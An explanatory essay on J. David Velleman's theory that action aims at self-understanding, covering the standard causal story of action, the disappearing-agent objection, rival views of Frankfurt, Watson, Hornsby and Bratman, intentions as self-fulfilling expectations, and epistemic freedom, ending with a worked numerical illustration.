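# Self-Understanding as the Aim of Action

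## What does it mean to say that action has an aim of its own?

Philosophers of action ask what separates the things people do from the things that merely happen in them. The American philosopher J. David Velleman has argued since 1989 that the difference comes from a drive toward self-understanding. In his view, people want to know what they are doing and why, and their behaviour becomes action when this desire helps to guide it. His theory is a leading example of constitutivism, the view that standards for action follow from what it is to act or to be an agent.

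Velleman's book *How We Get Along* (2009) begins with someone who is sobbing uncontrollably, then gets hold of herself and settles down to have a good cry. *Responses to Critics* (Velleman 2014) explains the change. At first the sobs are only an outlet for grief. Then she notices the grief, sees what there is to cry about, and crying strikes her as the thing that makes sense to do. She goes on crying, and her understanding of it now helps to sustain it. If she had found nothing to cry about, she would have wondered why she was crying, and the tears would have tapered off.

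The good cry has four features that the sobbing lacked. She knows what she is doing, whereas at first she may not even have realised that she was crying. It is up to her whether to carry on. She could commit herself to it in advance, as people do when they put off a cry until the guests have gone. And she cries for a reason, whereas her earlier tears had only a cause. Velleman argues that the drive toward self-understanding accounts for all four. On his view, an action is behaviour guided by a disposition to do what makes sense to the person doing it, and this disposition arises from that drive.

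In *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman (2004) says that an action "makes sense" to an agent, or is intelligible, when she can explain it by her motives and circumstances. A cruel act can therefore be intelligible to her when a kind one is not. In everyday talk, what it "makes sense" to do is often just what one has good reason to do, but that reading would make the thesis circular.

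*How We Get Along* develops the idea by comparing action to theatre. A method actor really feels the character's emotion and channels it into behaviour that suits the character. Without a script, the actor is improvising. Without a fictional character either, he is improvising as himself, with real feelings in real circumstances, and is still guided by what it would make sense for someone like him to do. Hazlett (2009), in a review of *How We Get Along*, found the comparison unconvincing throughout but added that the theory did not seem to depend on it. He is probably right that it does not, since the crying case does not involve the theatre.

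### Chess and belief

Velleman calls self-understanding the constitutive aim of action: an aim that an activity must have in order to be that activity. Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, gives the definition in general form. Let *A* be a type of event or attitude and *G* a goal. Then *A* constitutively aims at *G* if and only if

1. each instance of *A* aims at *G*, and
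2. aiming at *G* is part of what makes something an instance of *A*.

Chess is the usual illustration. Two people who move the pieces legally but without any thought of checkmate are not playing chess. One objection is that people sometimes play to lose. Velleman (1996), in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, considers a player who wants to lose to a sensitive eight-year-old. To lose the game, he has to keep playing it, which means pursuing its object, "however insincerely or ineffectually". If he starts pushing pieces about at random, the child can fairly complain that he isn't playing any more. Katsafanas instead describes the case as a more complex version of chess, in which a further aim modifies or overrules the aim of checkmate. His description is easier to accept, because it is hard to say in what sense an adult who carefully throws the game is still pursuing checkmate, and Velleman's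 "however insincerely" has to be read very broadly to include him.

A constitutive aim brings a standard of success with it. If sacrificing a pawn would bring checkmate closer, that counts in favour of the sacrifice for anyone playing chess, bold or timid. But an activity can have a standard of success without having a constitutive aim. Velleman's example is the book symposium, where a contribution succeeds only if it addresses views the book actually contains, though people can contribute without aiming to do that.

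Velleman's other model is belief, which Bernard Williams had described as aiming at the truth. Believing a proposition involves regarding it as true, but so does assuming it for the sake of argument or imagining it. Velleman argues that the three differ in the purpose for which one regards the proposition as true. Someone who assumes it does so to set up a possibility for testing, and someone who imagines it may do so to stir or satisfy a desire. Someone who believes it accepts it with the aim of accepting it if and only if it is true.

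This aim need not be a conscious project. A man may badly want to go on believing that his business is sound, and not care whether it is, but he still has a belief if his cognitive faculties continue to track the truth by responding to the accounts. The aim also need not succeed. Velleman can allow that evolution may have disposed people to overestimate their own popularity, since he claims only that beliefs are subject to mechanisms designed to make them true, however much other mechanisms interfere. But a person with no inclination at all to be swayed by signs of truth on some topic has no beliefs about it, not even irrational ones.

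Velleman says the same of action. A person's movements count as action only if they aim at intelligibility, in addition to whatever else they aim at. Movements without that aim are not actions at all, so they can't be bad actions. The standard of intelligibility therefore applies to every action.

The analogies show what a constitutive aim would be, but they do not show that action has one. Katsafanas points out that chess, a game with rules and a set outcome, is the sort of thing that would have such an aim, whereas actions include walking to a store, robbing a store, deciding to take a nap and listening to a concert. It is not obvious that these have anything interesting in common. When the philosopher Alfred Mele complained that nobody had shown action to resemble belief in this respect, Velleman agreed that he had no deductive proof. He argues instead by inference to the best explanation,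 so his hypothesis is supported only to the extent that it explains well features of agency that are otherwise hard to explain.

### A motive about other motives

Most actions have a goal, but Velleman uses a reflex to show that having a goal is not enough to make a movement an action. A child knocks a glass off the table and your hand shoots out to catch it before you fully realise that it is falling. The movement has a goal, and it fits the standard story, on which an action is behaviour caused by a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. But you did not direct it the way you would direct a catch if an older child held up the glass and called "Here, catch!"

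On Velleman's account, the reflex lacks a further aim that is not one of the agent's ends. An end is something an agent has in view as a possible object of action, so only a creature that is already an agent can have one. The aim that turns behaviour into action must therefore be one that a creature can have before it is an agent. Directing one's behaviour also cannot be a further action, because that action would need directing too, and so on without limit. Velleman compares action to work performed under management, where managing the work is a real activity but not another piece of the work.

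The later writings develop this into a distinction between two levels of motive. Grief, hunger and ambition are first-order motives. The drive toward self-understanding is a second-order motive, concerned with how one acts on the others, and it can only reinforce or oppose them. The person in the example cries out of grief, not in order to understand herself, and the second-order drive reinforces the crying because grief explains it. Similarly, a hungry person eats out of hunger. If she found herself at the refrigerator an hour after a large dinner, with no appetite, the same drive would tend to make her stop and wonder what she was doing there.

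The aim is also conditional. An agent aims to do things *only if* they make sense, and needs some other motive for doing them in the first place. A sensible agent does not try to perform as many intelligible actions as possible, just as a sensible believer does not try to collect as many truths as possible.

Phil Clark, one of the commentators whom Velleman answered in 2014, thought that this condition defeated the theory. Someone looking for her keys needs only the aim of finding those keys, not a standing aim of finding whatever she looks for. Likewise, Clark argued, someone making shrimp Alfredo needs only the aim of understanding what he does about that dish. Different agents would then have different aims on different occasions, and no single standard would apply to them all.

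Velleman replied that an aim tied to one dish could play no part in choosing between dishes. Before the cook decides, he is after whichever option makes more sense. The search is also a poor model, because a person who has not yet decided to look for her keys may have no aim with respect to finding them, whereas anyone who even considers an action already aims to do it only if it will make sense. This answers the objection as Clark put it, but a defender of Clark could still say that an aim covering tonight's options is enough for tonight's choice. Velleman can reply that a general aim is easier to explain, since it would be the ordinary human wish to understand the world, applied to oneself.

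### Why a philosopher would want such an aim

An old problem about reasons motivates this view. In a case adapted from Katsafanas, Allen would gain an inheritance by murdering his uncle, is sure he would get away with it, and feels no reluctance. If reasons depend on what a person wants, as Williams held, Allen seems to have no reason not to kill him. If they don't, someone has to show why Allen ought to care about something that doesn't matter to him, and it is hard to do that without assuming the value in dispute. Velleman thought this so difficult that he called himself a "fainthearted externalist". An externalist believes in reasons that hold whatever the agent wants.

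Saying that everyone should care about doing what is rational, or best, doesn't help until somebody specifies what makes an action rational. Without that, it is like sending a man out to hunt for something described only as "the quarry".

Velleman supposes that all reasons for acting work through a single inclination, and that this inclination distinguishes agents from everything else. Reasons would then depend on a motive, as Williams wanted, but they would still apply to every agent, because anyone who can have reasons for acting has that motive. Clark (2014), in *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency*, describes such demands as objective because they are part of the practical point of view, though not part of the fabric of the world. Velleman calls the approach Kantian, since Kant too looked for a standard that anyone is committed to in deciding to act. He hopes to base the norms of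 practical reasoning on a "non-normative foundation", a fact about what action is that assumes nothing about what is worth doing. Whether an agent must accept a standard's authority just because she has the aim is a further dispute.

Katsafanas observes that a constitutivist theory is less interesting the more it builds into its starting conception of action. If we define driving as operating a vehicle in obedience to the traffic laws, it follows trivially that every driver has reason to stop at red lights. Velleman builds in fairly little. He starts from the fact that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without having to observe themselves, but this supports only modest conclusions. Killing an uncle for his money is easy to explain, so although the standard of intelligibility applies to Allen, he doesn't obviously violate it. Velleman accepts a limit like this, claiming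 in *How We Get Along* only that the aim of making sense favours morality, "without requiring or guaranteeing it".

Others have proposed different aims for action. An ancient tradition holds that every action aims at the good. Christine Korsgaard argues that action is self-constitution, the work of making oneself a unified agent. Katsafanas, drawing on Nietzsche, argues that action aims in part at meeting and overcoming resistance, which Nietzsche called the will to power. Velleman objects that if "the good" means whatever an action happens to aim at, it gives no common standard. If it means something of real worth, the theory cannot account for people who knowingly pursue what they think is bad.

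### How the view changed

In *Practical Reflection* (1989), Velleman made the desire for self-knowledge the central motive in human behaviour and treated an intention as a kind of belief about what one will do. In two 1992 papers, he attacked the idea that agents must see some good in what they do ("The Guise of the Good") and asked how an agent, as opposed to a mere event, can bring something about ("What Happens When Someone Acts?"). In the 1996 essay, he tentatively named the constitutive aim "autonomy", or conscious control of one's behaviour. When he collected these papers in *The Possibility of Practical Reason* (2000), he disowned the end of that essay as "tortured" and "unworkable", and described the aim as a grasp of one's movements that also explains them. In 2004 he withdrew the suggestion that the aim might belong to some subsystem and not to the agent. He also gave up trying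 to reduce the norms of belief to natural facts, and said that people adopt such norms to ratify and regularise what their minds already do. In *How We Get Along* (2009), he combined the theory with his work on narrative and extended it from one person's self-understanding to the shared ways of life in which people make sense to each other. In his 2014 replies, prompted by Clark, he insisted that the aim is common to all actions.

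## Where is the agent, if beliefs and desires cause what we do?

Velleman's theory grew out of a complaint about the standard story, which Donald Davidson made the usual view among analytic philosophers with a paper of 1963. Velleman (1992), in *What Happens When Someone Acts?*, set the story out roughly as follows:

1. Someone wants something and believes that a certain action would help to bring it about.
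2. The desire and the belief justify the action, and together they cause an intention to perform it.
3. The intention causes the person's body to move in the corresponding way.
4. If these causes operate normally, the movements amount to an action, and the desire and the belief are the person's reason for it.

Suppose you want the cup on the table and believe that you can get it by stretching out your arm. You form the intention, your arm goes out, and you get the cup. For the movement to be intentional, the desire and belief must cause it in the normal way. This requirement excludes cases such as Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens. A desire and a matching belief caused the movement, but he didn't drop the man intentionally. Davidson at first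 held that having an intention just is having a suitable desire and belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers of action now widely think that intentions are something more, and Velleman's version treats them as a separate stage in the causal sequence.

Velleman complains that in the story where beliefs and desires cause what we do, "nobody—that is, no person—does anything", a line Clarke quotes in *Free Will, Agent Causation, and "Disappearing Agents"*. Each event inside a person causes the next, and the person is only the place where they happen.

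In *The Disappearing Agent as an Exclusion Problem*, Himmelreich finds this worry as early as 1961, when A. I. Melden wrote that an agent whose conduct was caused by desires and beliefs would be a "helpless victim". Himmelreich reconstructs the argument from two premises: agents cause the results of their actions, and a result is caused either by the agent or by events in her, never by both. An account on which desires and beliefs cause the result therefore leaves the agent no causal role. Velleman himself wrote in 2020 that nerve impulses and muscle contractions "crowd me out of being the cause".

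There is good reason to doubt that the two kinds of cause compete. In Clarke's example, water still dissolves sugar when a chemist explains the process as a series of events. An agent's doing something might likewise consist in events of the right kind. Velleman's solution takes this form, because he does not believe that agents are causes over and above the states and events in them. He also conceded, as Clarke notes, that the standard story is enough for some action. His target was "human action par excellence", which he distinguished from both free action and action for which someone is morally responsible. In his later terminology, the standard story describes activity but not action. The slogan that nobody does anything is therefore too strong, and Clarke calls Velleman's use of the phrase "disappearing agent" misleading.

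Pereboom uses the same phrase for a different argument, about whether anyone controls a decision that prior events leave open. He thinks the general argument about action is significantly weaker than his own. It is weak if it rests on competition between agents and events. Velleman gives the argument better support with a case where desires cause a person's behaviour in the normal way and the person still seems not to be its author.

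### The quarrel

A man has long looked forward to meeting an old friend to settle a minor difference. The friend's offhand remarks provoke him, his replies get louder and sharper, and the two part in anger. Thinking it over later, he realises that in the weeks before the meeting his grievances had hardened into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution made his replies so sharp.

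Every stage of the standard story is present. The man's desires caused a decision, and the decision caused his words. He was not compelled, and nothing like the climber's nerves interfered. Yet he can believe that the decision formed in him without his making it and took effect without his help, and he might say that his resentment was speaking, not he.

People do say such things, often as an excuse, and the friend would be entitled to reject the excuse. Velleman can agree, because he separates full-blooded action from responsibility. But he needs a clearer case than this one. The man did not know what he was up to, had not considered whether to end the friendship, and may not have approved of ending it. We cannot tell from the quarrel alone which of these explains why he played no part in the break.

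### Standing behind a desire

Harry Frankfurt had already described someone who knows what he is doing and still seems not to take part in it, a drug addict who hates his addiction but whose craving drives him to take the drug anyway. Frankfurt thought that this addict does not identify with the desire that moves him. He wants the drug, but he also has a higher-order desire, which is a desire not to act on that craving. A willing addict has the same craving and is glad to be moved by it. On this view, a person takes part in an action when a higher-order desire supports the desire behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes much of the later work on "full-blooded" agency, including Velleman's, to Frankfurt's influence.

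Gary Watson objected that a higher-order desire is only another desire. The addict might have absorbed the wish to be clean from nagging relatives and feel as little attached to it as to the craving. Adding a third desire to support that wish raises the same question about the third. Watson proposed instead that an action is fully a person's own when it fits her values, meaning what she judges worth having or doing.

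Velleman replied that people can be estranged from their values too. Someone brought up to think pleasure sinful, for example, may go on condemning his own enjoyments and giving them up, while feeling that these judgments come from his upbringing and not from him. A defender of Frankfurt could treat identification as a basic mental act in which the person sides with a desire, but then the account depends on an agent who takes sides, which is what it needed to explain.

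Frankfurt and Watson each pick out a mental state and claim that the agent takes part in an action whenever that state is involved. But we can imagine the agent regarding either state as one more thing going on in his head and wondering whether to go along with it. Velleman concluded that whatever plays the agent's role must be something the agent cannot regard in this way.

### A motive at work in its own review

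Velleman's positive argument has four steps:

1. The agent's part in action is to review the motives that might move him and to add weight to some of them.
2. Whatever plays this part cannot come under review without being at work in the review.
3. Only a motive to act in accordance with reasons meets this condition.
4. Reasons for an action are considerations in the light of which it would make sense to the agent. The motive to act in accordance with reasons is therefore the drive toward self-understanding.

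The man in the quarrel might notice halfway through that he is shouting. He might see that he is angry enough to end the friendship, and remember that he came to mend it. If he then apologised, we would say that he sided with one motive against another. Velleman supposes that a further motive in him would make the difference, by adding its force to the motive with the better reasons behind it. He calls this motive "functionally identical to the agent" (quoted by Clarke) because it does what we credit the agent with doing.

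The requirement about review excludes the earlier candidates. An addict can consider whether to act on his wish to be clean without that wish playing any part in his thinking. A motive to act for reasons seems different. Suppose someone decides that living by reasons has made his life dull, and resolves to follow his whims. If the dullness was his reason, he made that resolution from the motive he wanted to suppress. He can switch the motive off, and Velleman mentions taking drugs or dozing off, but he stops functioning as an agent while it is off.

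This shows that a motive to act for reasons passes the test, but not that it is the only thing that does. Memory and attention are also at work whenever people review their motives, but they are poor candidates because they don't add weight to any motive. A dislike of being undecided is harder to exclude, since it pushes people toward a choice and may well be active while they deliberate. Velleman would have to say that patient people can deliberate without it, which is probably true.

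A more serious problem is that "a motive to act in accordance with reasons" is ambiguous. It could mean a motive to act for some reason or other. Every agent must have that motive, but it doesn't help them choose when there are reasons on both sides, as there are for apologising and for walking out. Or it could mean a motive to act for the *better* reasons. That would help with the choice, but people seem able to lose or defy it and still be agents. A woman who stays for another drink, though she thinks she has better reason to go home, acts for a reason, and staying is her own doing. Velleman needs a single motive that every agent must have and that can also settle the choice between conflicting reasons.

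His 2004 replies suggest an answer. He holds that reasons can influence people who do not judge them to be reasons. The woman may be wrong about which considerations are influencing her, so she can act for reasons even when she does not do what she judges she has most reason to do. Her weakness of will therefore does not prove that the motive has gone. But this answer works only if people can respond to a reason without recognising it as one.

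### From reasons to self-understanding

Identifying this motive with a drive toward self-understanding is supposed to provide that. *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* finds promise in the idea that people can respond to something as a reason without representing it as one, but concludes that the idea requires a reductive account of reasons, one that explains what a reason is in other terms. Velleman has such an account. In his view, a hungry person who sees that her hunger would explain her eating is already responding to a reason, whether or not she thinks of it as one. Intelligibility also comes in degrees, so the same drive could be present in every agent and still favour one option over another.

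But neither the quarrel nor the addict's case directly supports identifying the motive to act for reasons with the desire to understand oneself. That identification comes from Velleman's theory of reasons, which needs its own defence. Someone who believes that a reason is a fact that makes an action good can accept the earlier steps of the argument, including the motive to act for reasons, but hold that a wish to do what is worth doing plays the agent's role. The agent would then need no special interest in understanding himself.

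The drive toward self-understanding also has to pass the test about review. Suppose a man decides that he thinks about himself too much and that it is making him miserable. He is reviewing his wish to understand himself, and at first he seems to be doing so because he wants to be happier. Velleman could reply that when the man asks what to do about his misery, he is looking for something that would make sense for someone that miserable to do. That description is correct if deliberation is always a search for what makes sense, but anyone who doubts the theory will doubt the description too. Clark's objection about the shrimp Alfredo also applies. Even if the man wants to understand what he does about his misery, he may have no general wish to understand whatever he does.

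The 1992 argument therefore makes a fair case that *some* motive plays the agent's role in deliberation. The claim that this motive is a drive to understand oneself is a hypothesis still to be judged by what it explains.

Velleman's account explains the quarrel fairly well. The man didn't know he had resolved to end the friendship, so his drive to make sense of himself could neither support nor oppose that resolution. The addict is a harder case, because taking the drug makes perfect sense to him given his craving. Velleman can still deny that the addict is fully the author of what he does. Full authorship requires understanding to guide behaviour, not just accompany it, and the craving would have driven him to the drug whether or not taking it made sense to him.

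### Can anyone disown the drive?

In 2004, Velleman withdrew his suggestion that the aim of action might belong to a "sub-personal" system, like those that regulate the body, and not to the agent. He explains in his replies that a person can stand back from bodily reactions, such as sweaty palms in unfamiliar company or a swollen nose around a cat, and disapprove of them. If regulating his behaviour to make it intelligible were like that, he could stand back from it too, and Velleman's account would have no advantage over Frankfurt's.

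Instead, he now wrote, the inclination toward the aim "is the agent, functionally speaking", because behaviour that it guides is the agent's own doing.

Velleman uses a comparison with eyesight to explain why he thinks no one can get outside their own understanding. If you look in a mirror at the point between your eyes from which you see everything, it appears some distance away, but you are still looking from that point. Similarly, you can study your own understanding as if it were separate from you, but you use that same understanding to do it. Velleman argues that without a drive to understand, a person's thoughts would not be coherent enough to make up a point of view.

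One can turn Velleman's argument against Frankfurt on Velleman's own view. The unwilling addict's craving stays active in him even while he deplores it, but nobody concludes that the craving is the agent. It is unclear, then, why it should matter that the drive toward self-understanding stays active while someone deplores it. A woman might find her constant need to explain herself to herself tiresome, and envy people who just get on with things. She seems as estranged from this need as the addict is from his craving. Velleman grants part of this objection, saying that an agent who cannot withdraw from his intellectual drives does not have to approve of them.

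She still differs from the addict, whose craving moves him toward the drug but plays no part in his opposition to that craving. He can resist it, even if he loses. If Velleman is right, the woman cannot resist her need to understand in the same way, because it is through that need that she backs or opposes any motive. The drive therefore escapes his objection to Frankfurt and Watson, whose candidates for the agent's role could go on moving an agent who had withdrawn his support. But Velleman gives up Frankfurt's question of when a motive is truly one's own. He counts the drive as the agent because of what it does, whether or not anyone endorses it. A philosopher who thinks that authorship requires endorsement could fairly object that he is answering a different question.

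### People and their parts

Jennifer Hornsby (2004), in *Agency and Alienation*, rejects the search for a state that plays the role of the agent. Such a state, she writes, "brings too little too late". It is too little because agents are whole human beings, not inhabitants of their own minds, and too late because human beings are already involved in whatever leads up to their actions.

Hornsby imagines Jane, who learns all about the nerve impulses involved in moving an arm from an account that never mentions the creature whose arm it is. Jane would understand how a limb comes to move, Hornsby argues, but not what it is for someone to move his arm intentionally. Adding another state to the account would not help her. Hornsby also finds it odd that Velleman thinks the standard story is good enough for people who are depressed, addicted or half-hearted. If the story leaves people out, it leaves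 them out in those cases too. An addict injecting heroin is still a person doing something, and we can describe her as lacking self-control only because she is the sort of being that might have had it.

Hornsby (2004), in *Agency and Actions*, adds cases in which there is no bodily movement for a mental state to cause. Someone who wants revenge on a producer might spoil the show by putting a sleeping tablet in the principal performer's drink, or just by failing to turn up. In both cases, we can explain what she did by saying that she wanted revenge. But if she stayed at home, no movement of hers spoiled the show. Hornsby infers that such explanations are about a person, not about what set off a movement.

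Velleman can accept that people, not their motives, are agents. On his view, when the drive toward self-understanding guides someone's behaviour, *she* has acted, and her acting consists in that guidance. In Clarke's general version of this position, what an agent does may be nothing over and above a process involving events and states, even if no one can define one in terms of the other. Hornsby replies that no combination of states and events, in a picture without human beings, could amount to someone's doing something intentionally. But this is very nearly the conclusion she needs to prove. Jane's puzzlement doesn't prove it either, because someone who knew all about the molecules in a glass but had never heard of liquids might be just as puzzled about what it is for water to flow.

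Hornsby is more convincing about ordinary life. Someone puts on her coat, leaves the office and buys the evening newspaper before catching the bus home. She expresses no deep values, hardly deliberates and displays no special self-knowledge, yet nothing is wrong with her agency, and we can explain what she does without any special ingredient. Hornsby thinks that people can be better or worse agents in many respects, including self-control, sensitivity to circumstances and wholeheartedness, and that no single state separates real agency from defective agency. She notes that Mele, who otherwise defends the standard story, agrees that no single state corresponds to Velleman's agency par excellence.

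In 2004, Velleman defended his approach against Mele by arguing that philosophers should begin with paradigm cases. How far behaviour can depart from these cases and still count as action varies with the context. He allowed that the human capacity to chew gum may raise interesting questions, but said they are "nothing compared with" those raised by our capacity to choose between possible futures for good reason. This is a fair defence of his choice of examples, but it doesn't show that the paradigm cases owe their status to one motive rather than to the range of capacities that Hornsby describes.

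Michael Bratman also thinks that the standard story needs an addition, which he finds in planning. People have policies about their own motives. Someone may, for example, have a policy of giving no weight to grudges when he decides how to treat a friend. For Bratman, such policies make up the agent's own standpoint because they organise his thought and conduct over time, and so help to make him the same person from one year to the next. If the man in the quarrel had such a policy, his resentment affected what he did despite it. Hornsby believes that this proposal has the same fault as the standard story, since it too puts mental states where a person should be.

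A policy also fails Velleman's test, because anyone can reconsider a policy about grudges and drop it. Bratman could answer that the test is too strict, since a constitution settles who governs people until they amend it. Velleman could then ask what part the person played in adopting the policy. If the person adopted it under a further policy, the regress that troubled Frankfurt begins again. If it grew out of his desires, it might have formed without his involvement, like the resolution to end the friendship. A motive that he had before he adopted any policy would avoid both problems, and this is the best reason for preferring Velleman's answer to Bratman's.

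## How does a wish to understand oneself lead to a choice?

Velleman thinks that people's curiosity about their own behaviour can affect what they do, because expecting to do something can help to make them do it. Curiosity about other things, such as tomorrow's weather, does not usually change them. He uses the two ways of catching a glass to explain how an expectation can influence action.

### What the reflex lacks

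You can catch a falling glass by reflex or on purpose. In both cases, a desire to save the glass moves your hand, your eyes guide it, and you are aware of the movement. Velleman concludes that neither the goal nor the coordination distinguishes the two. You consciously control the deliberate catch, whereas the reflex is over before you can take control.

Conscious control does not have to extend to every detail. A skilled catcher can leave the position of her fingers to habit, as long as she controls whether she makes the catch. The movement does not need a goal either. If an old friend walks into your office unannounced, you smile before you can control it, but if you see her coming, you have time to turn the same smile into a deliberate expression of surprise.

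Velleman prefers the view that your awareness of what you are doing is the means by which you control it, because Elizabeth Anscombe and other philosophers had observed that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without finding out by watching themselves or looking inward. If the consciousness and the control just occurred together, or if controlling a movement made you conscious of it, you would have to find out in one of those ways, much as you find out that your hand has caught the falling glass.

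### Making an expectation true

A belief can come to match the facts in two ways. You can adjust the belief to the facts, as you do when you look out of the window and conclude it is raining. Or, if the belief is about your own behaviour, you can adjust your behaviour to the belief. Velleman calls knowledge of the second kind directive knowledge. He compares it with an older notion of practical knowledge, which Aquinas described as "the cause of what it understands".

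Directive knowledge differs from desire in how it represents an action, though the two are easy to confuse because both come before the action and help to cause it. A desire to put out your hand represents the movement as something to bring about, whereas the belief that you are going to put out your hand represents it as a future fact, so you are mistaken if your hand stays at your side.

It remains to explain why the belief would make your hand move. In Velleman's account, the deliberate catch happens as follows:

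1. You want to know what you are doing at the time you do it.
2. You can make sure of knowing by doing nothing until you expect to do it. The drive to know therefore restrains your other motives, including your desire to save the glass.
3. You come to expect that you will put out your hand to save the glass.
4. If you now put out your hand, you will know what you are doing. If you do anything else, your expectation will be wrong. The drive therefore stops restraining your desire to save the glass and reinforces it.
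5. Your hand goes out, and the expectation has made itself true.

Velleman first attributed this sequence to an inclination toward conscious control. In his 2004 replies, he attributed it to the wish to know what one is doing. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy had asked whether agents are supposed to want to know what they are doing or what they are going to do. Velleman answered that they want to know what they are doing, and that they get this knowledge by knowing what they are going to do.

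Everyday experience only partly supports the claim that people hold back until they know what they will do. The woman who finds herself at the refrigerator with no appetite stops because she has lost track of what she is doing, but she has already walked there. Her case suggests that puzzlement can interrupt behaviour. Velleman needs the stronger claim that people do not normally begin to act without some expectation of what they will do. He can say that the expectation may come only a moment before the action, and that people need not put it into words.

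This sequence explains how an expectation leads to an action, but not why someone expects one action rather than another. If you only wanted to know *what* you were doing, you could satisfy that wish equally well by expecting to bark like a dog and then barking. But self-understanding also requires a description that explains why you are doing it. "Putting out my hand to save the glass" is such a description, because it includes a motive you have. You probably have no motive that would explain the barking.

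An agent controls which motive he acts on as well as how he moves. Velleman notes that even a robot can control whether its hand moves, but an agent controls whether he moves his hand *out of a desire to save the glass*. The agent understands his action as the result of both that motive and his own understanding of it.

Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, applies this to anger. A man's anger already disposes him to lash out. He recognises that he is angry and thinks of retaliating, which would make sense for someone in that state. The anger and the thought then together cause him to retaliate. In ordinary language, the anger is his motive and the thought his intention.

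### When is an expectation an intention?

Velleman had already described intentions as a special kind of belief in *Practical Reflection*. *Velleman on Intention* (Holton 2009) quotes a definition with four parts. An intention is an expectation, it helps to make itself true, the person has it because he wants it to come true, and part of what he expects is that it will work in this way. Each part of the definition excludes something we would not ordinarily call an intention.

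Because an intention is an expectation, hoping to do something is not sufficient for intending to do it. If a runner would love to finish a marathon but doubts that she can, then on this definition she does not intend to finish it, though she may intend to try. Other philosophers think she can intend to finish, and they reject intention cognitivism partly because of cases like hers.

The expectation must also be self-fulfilling, which excludes ordinary forecasts about yourself. You may expect to be hungry by noon, but you will be hungry whether or not you expect it.

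The definition mentions desire because people don't always intend what they knowingly bring about by expecting it. An insomniac may expect to lie awake and know that this expectation is keeping him awake. His expectation is self-fulfilling, but he does not intend to stay awake, because he wants to sleep. Holton finds it much more plausible to credit someone with an intention if a desire to stay awake motivates the belief. An example would be a night nurse who keeps herself awake by expecting to stay awake.

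The last part of the definition excludes wishful thinking that happens to work. Suppose a singer wants so badly to do well that she convinces herself she will, and her confidence improves her performance. Her desire motivates her expectation, and the expectation helps to fulfil itself. But she thinks it is a forecast based on her talent and does not realise that it helps her succeed. Someone with an intention understands that he will act partly because he expects to. Velleman expresses this with the word "hereby", as in "I'm hereby heading for the closet".

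If intentions are beliefs, we can see why people can plan around them. A woman who intends to be at the station at six believes that she will be there, so she can ask a friend to meet her. This view also explains why she should not intend to be somewhere else at six, since her beliefs ought to be consistent. But Holton points out that we could explain most of this by saying that intending *involves* believing, without treating them as the same state. The usefulness of intentions in planning therefore gives Velleman's definition only limited support.

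By 1996, Velleman no longer insisted on the word "belief". He required only that an intention be a state of "directive cognition", in which one accepts something as true in such a way as to make it true. This change does not answer critics who doubt that anyone is entitled to accept a claim before there is evidence for it, but it handles failed intentions better. Under the earlier definition, an intention must be self-fulfilling, so someone who fails to do what he expected to do never intended to do it. Under the later one, he did intend to do it, but his attempt to make something true by accepting it failed.

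### More than one prediction could come true

A woman is deciding between soup and a sandwich for lunch. She will have whichever one she expects to have, so either prediction would be correct, even though the two are incompatible. A waiter who silently guesses her order could be wrong, because his guess has no effect on what she chooses.

Velleman calls her freedom to make either prediction epistemic freedom. It depends on a distinction that Holton quotes in *Free Will XV*. The future is causally open if the laws of nature and the present state of the world don't determine it. It is epistemically open if there is no one way in which "we must describe the future as turning out" in order to describe it correctly. According to Holton, Velleman thinks we have epistemic but not metaphysical freedom.

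A person can have epistemic freedom even if her future is causally determined. Suppose the state of the world at breakfast already determines that the woman will have the soup, partly by determining that she will expect to have it. If she had expected to have the sandwich, she would have been right about that too. She therefore cannot work out what she will have just by collecting evidence, because some of the evidence depends on what she concludes.

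*Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* groups Velleman's account with others that try to capture how options appear to people who are deliberating, but it does not assume that these people really are free in the way they appear to be. Velleman offers little comfort to someone who fears that the past has already fixed her choices, since he shows only that she would have been right whichever option she had settled on. He more plausibly explains why deciding feels different from predicting what somebody else will do.

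There are limits to this freedom, which Velleman describes using an imaginary robot. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had proposed a robot that tells the story of a character called Gilbert as it moves about, so that if you hit the robot with a bat, Gilbert gets hit in the story. Velleman observes that a robot clever enough to do this could also do the reverse, announcing where Gilbert is going and then going there.

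In Velleman's version, one of the robot's subroutines directs it to the supply closet for new batteries, and another directs it to the library for a book that a professor has requested. The robot is also disposed to do what it has said it will do. This disposition is too weak to send it somewhere no other subroutine is directing it. But if the subroutines for the two errands are fairly evenly matched, the disposition can determine which errand the robot runs, so it can truthfully announce either one. Velleman thinks it then has "as much free will as a human being".

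Velleman thinks the robot should announce whichever of the two errands would continue its story more coherently. If neither would, the robot can add details about its situation until one does. He assumes that this will eventually work, which seems optimistic when the choice is between, for example, two identical cans of soup.

An errand cannot make sense only because the robot has announced it. If it could, every possible announcement would be equally good, and the robot would have no basis for choosing. Velleman therefore requires the action to make sense on some other ground first, usually because the subroutines competing for control, or the motives of a human being, explain it well. The drive toward self-understanding can then make the action more intelligible still.

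### A numerical illustration

The numbers in this example are illustrative and are not Velleman's. The woman wondering whether to stay for another drink can go home (option A) or stay (option B). She feels a slightly stronger desire to stay, so A has a first-order pull of 5.0 and B has a pull of 5.5. But she is tired, has an early start and thinks of herself as someone who leaves on time, so going home would make more sense to her. On a scale from 0 to 1, A has an intelligibility of 0.9 and B has 0.4.

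Let *w* be the weight of her drive toward self-understanding. The total motivation for each option is its first-order pull plus *w* times its intelligibility, so A has the stronger support when

5.0 + 0.9*w* > 5.5 + 0.4*w*.

This simplifies to *w* > 1. If the drive has no weight, she stays. If its weight is 2, her motivation to go home is stronger than her motivation to stay, at 6.8 to 6.3.

Now suppose that she settles on going home and says to herself, "I'm leaving." Staying would now surprise her, and she would have to explain why she had changed her mind. To represent this, let settling on either option raise its intelligibility by 0.1 and lower the other's by 0.3. With *w* = 2, the totals are:

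| | Going home (A) | Staying (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Before she settles on either | 5.0 + 2 × 0.9 = 6.8 | 5.5 + 2 × 0.4 = 6.3 |
| After she settles on going home | 5.0 + 2 × 1.0 = 7.0 | 5.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 5.7 |
| After she settles on staying | 5.0 + 2 × 0.6 = 6.2 | 5.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 6.5 |

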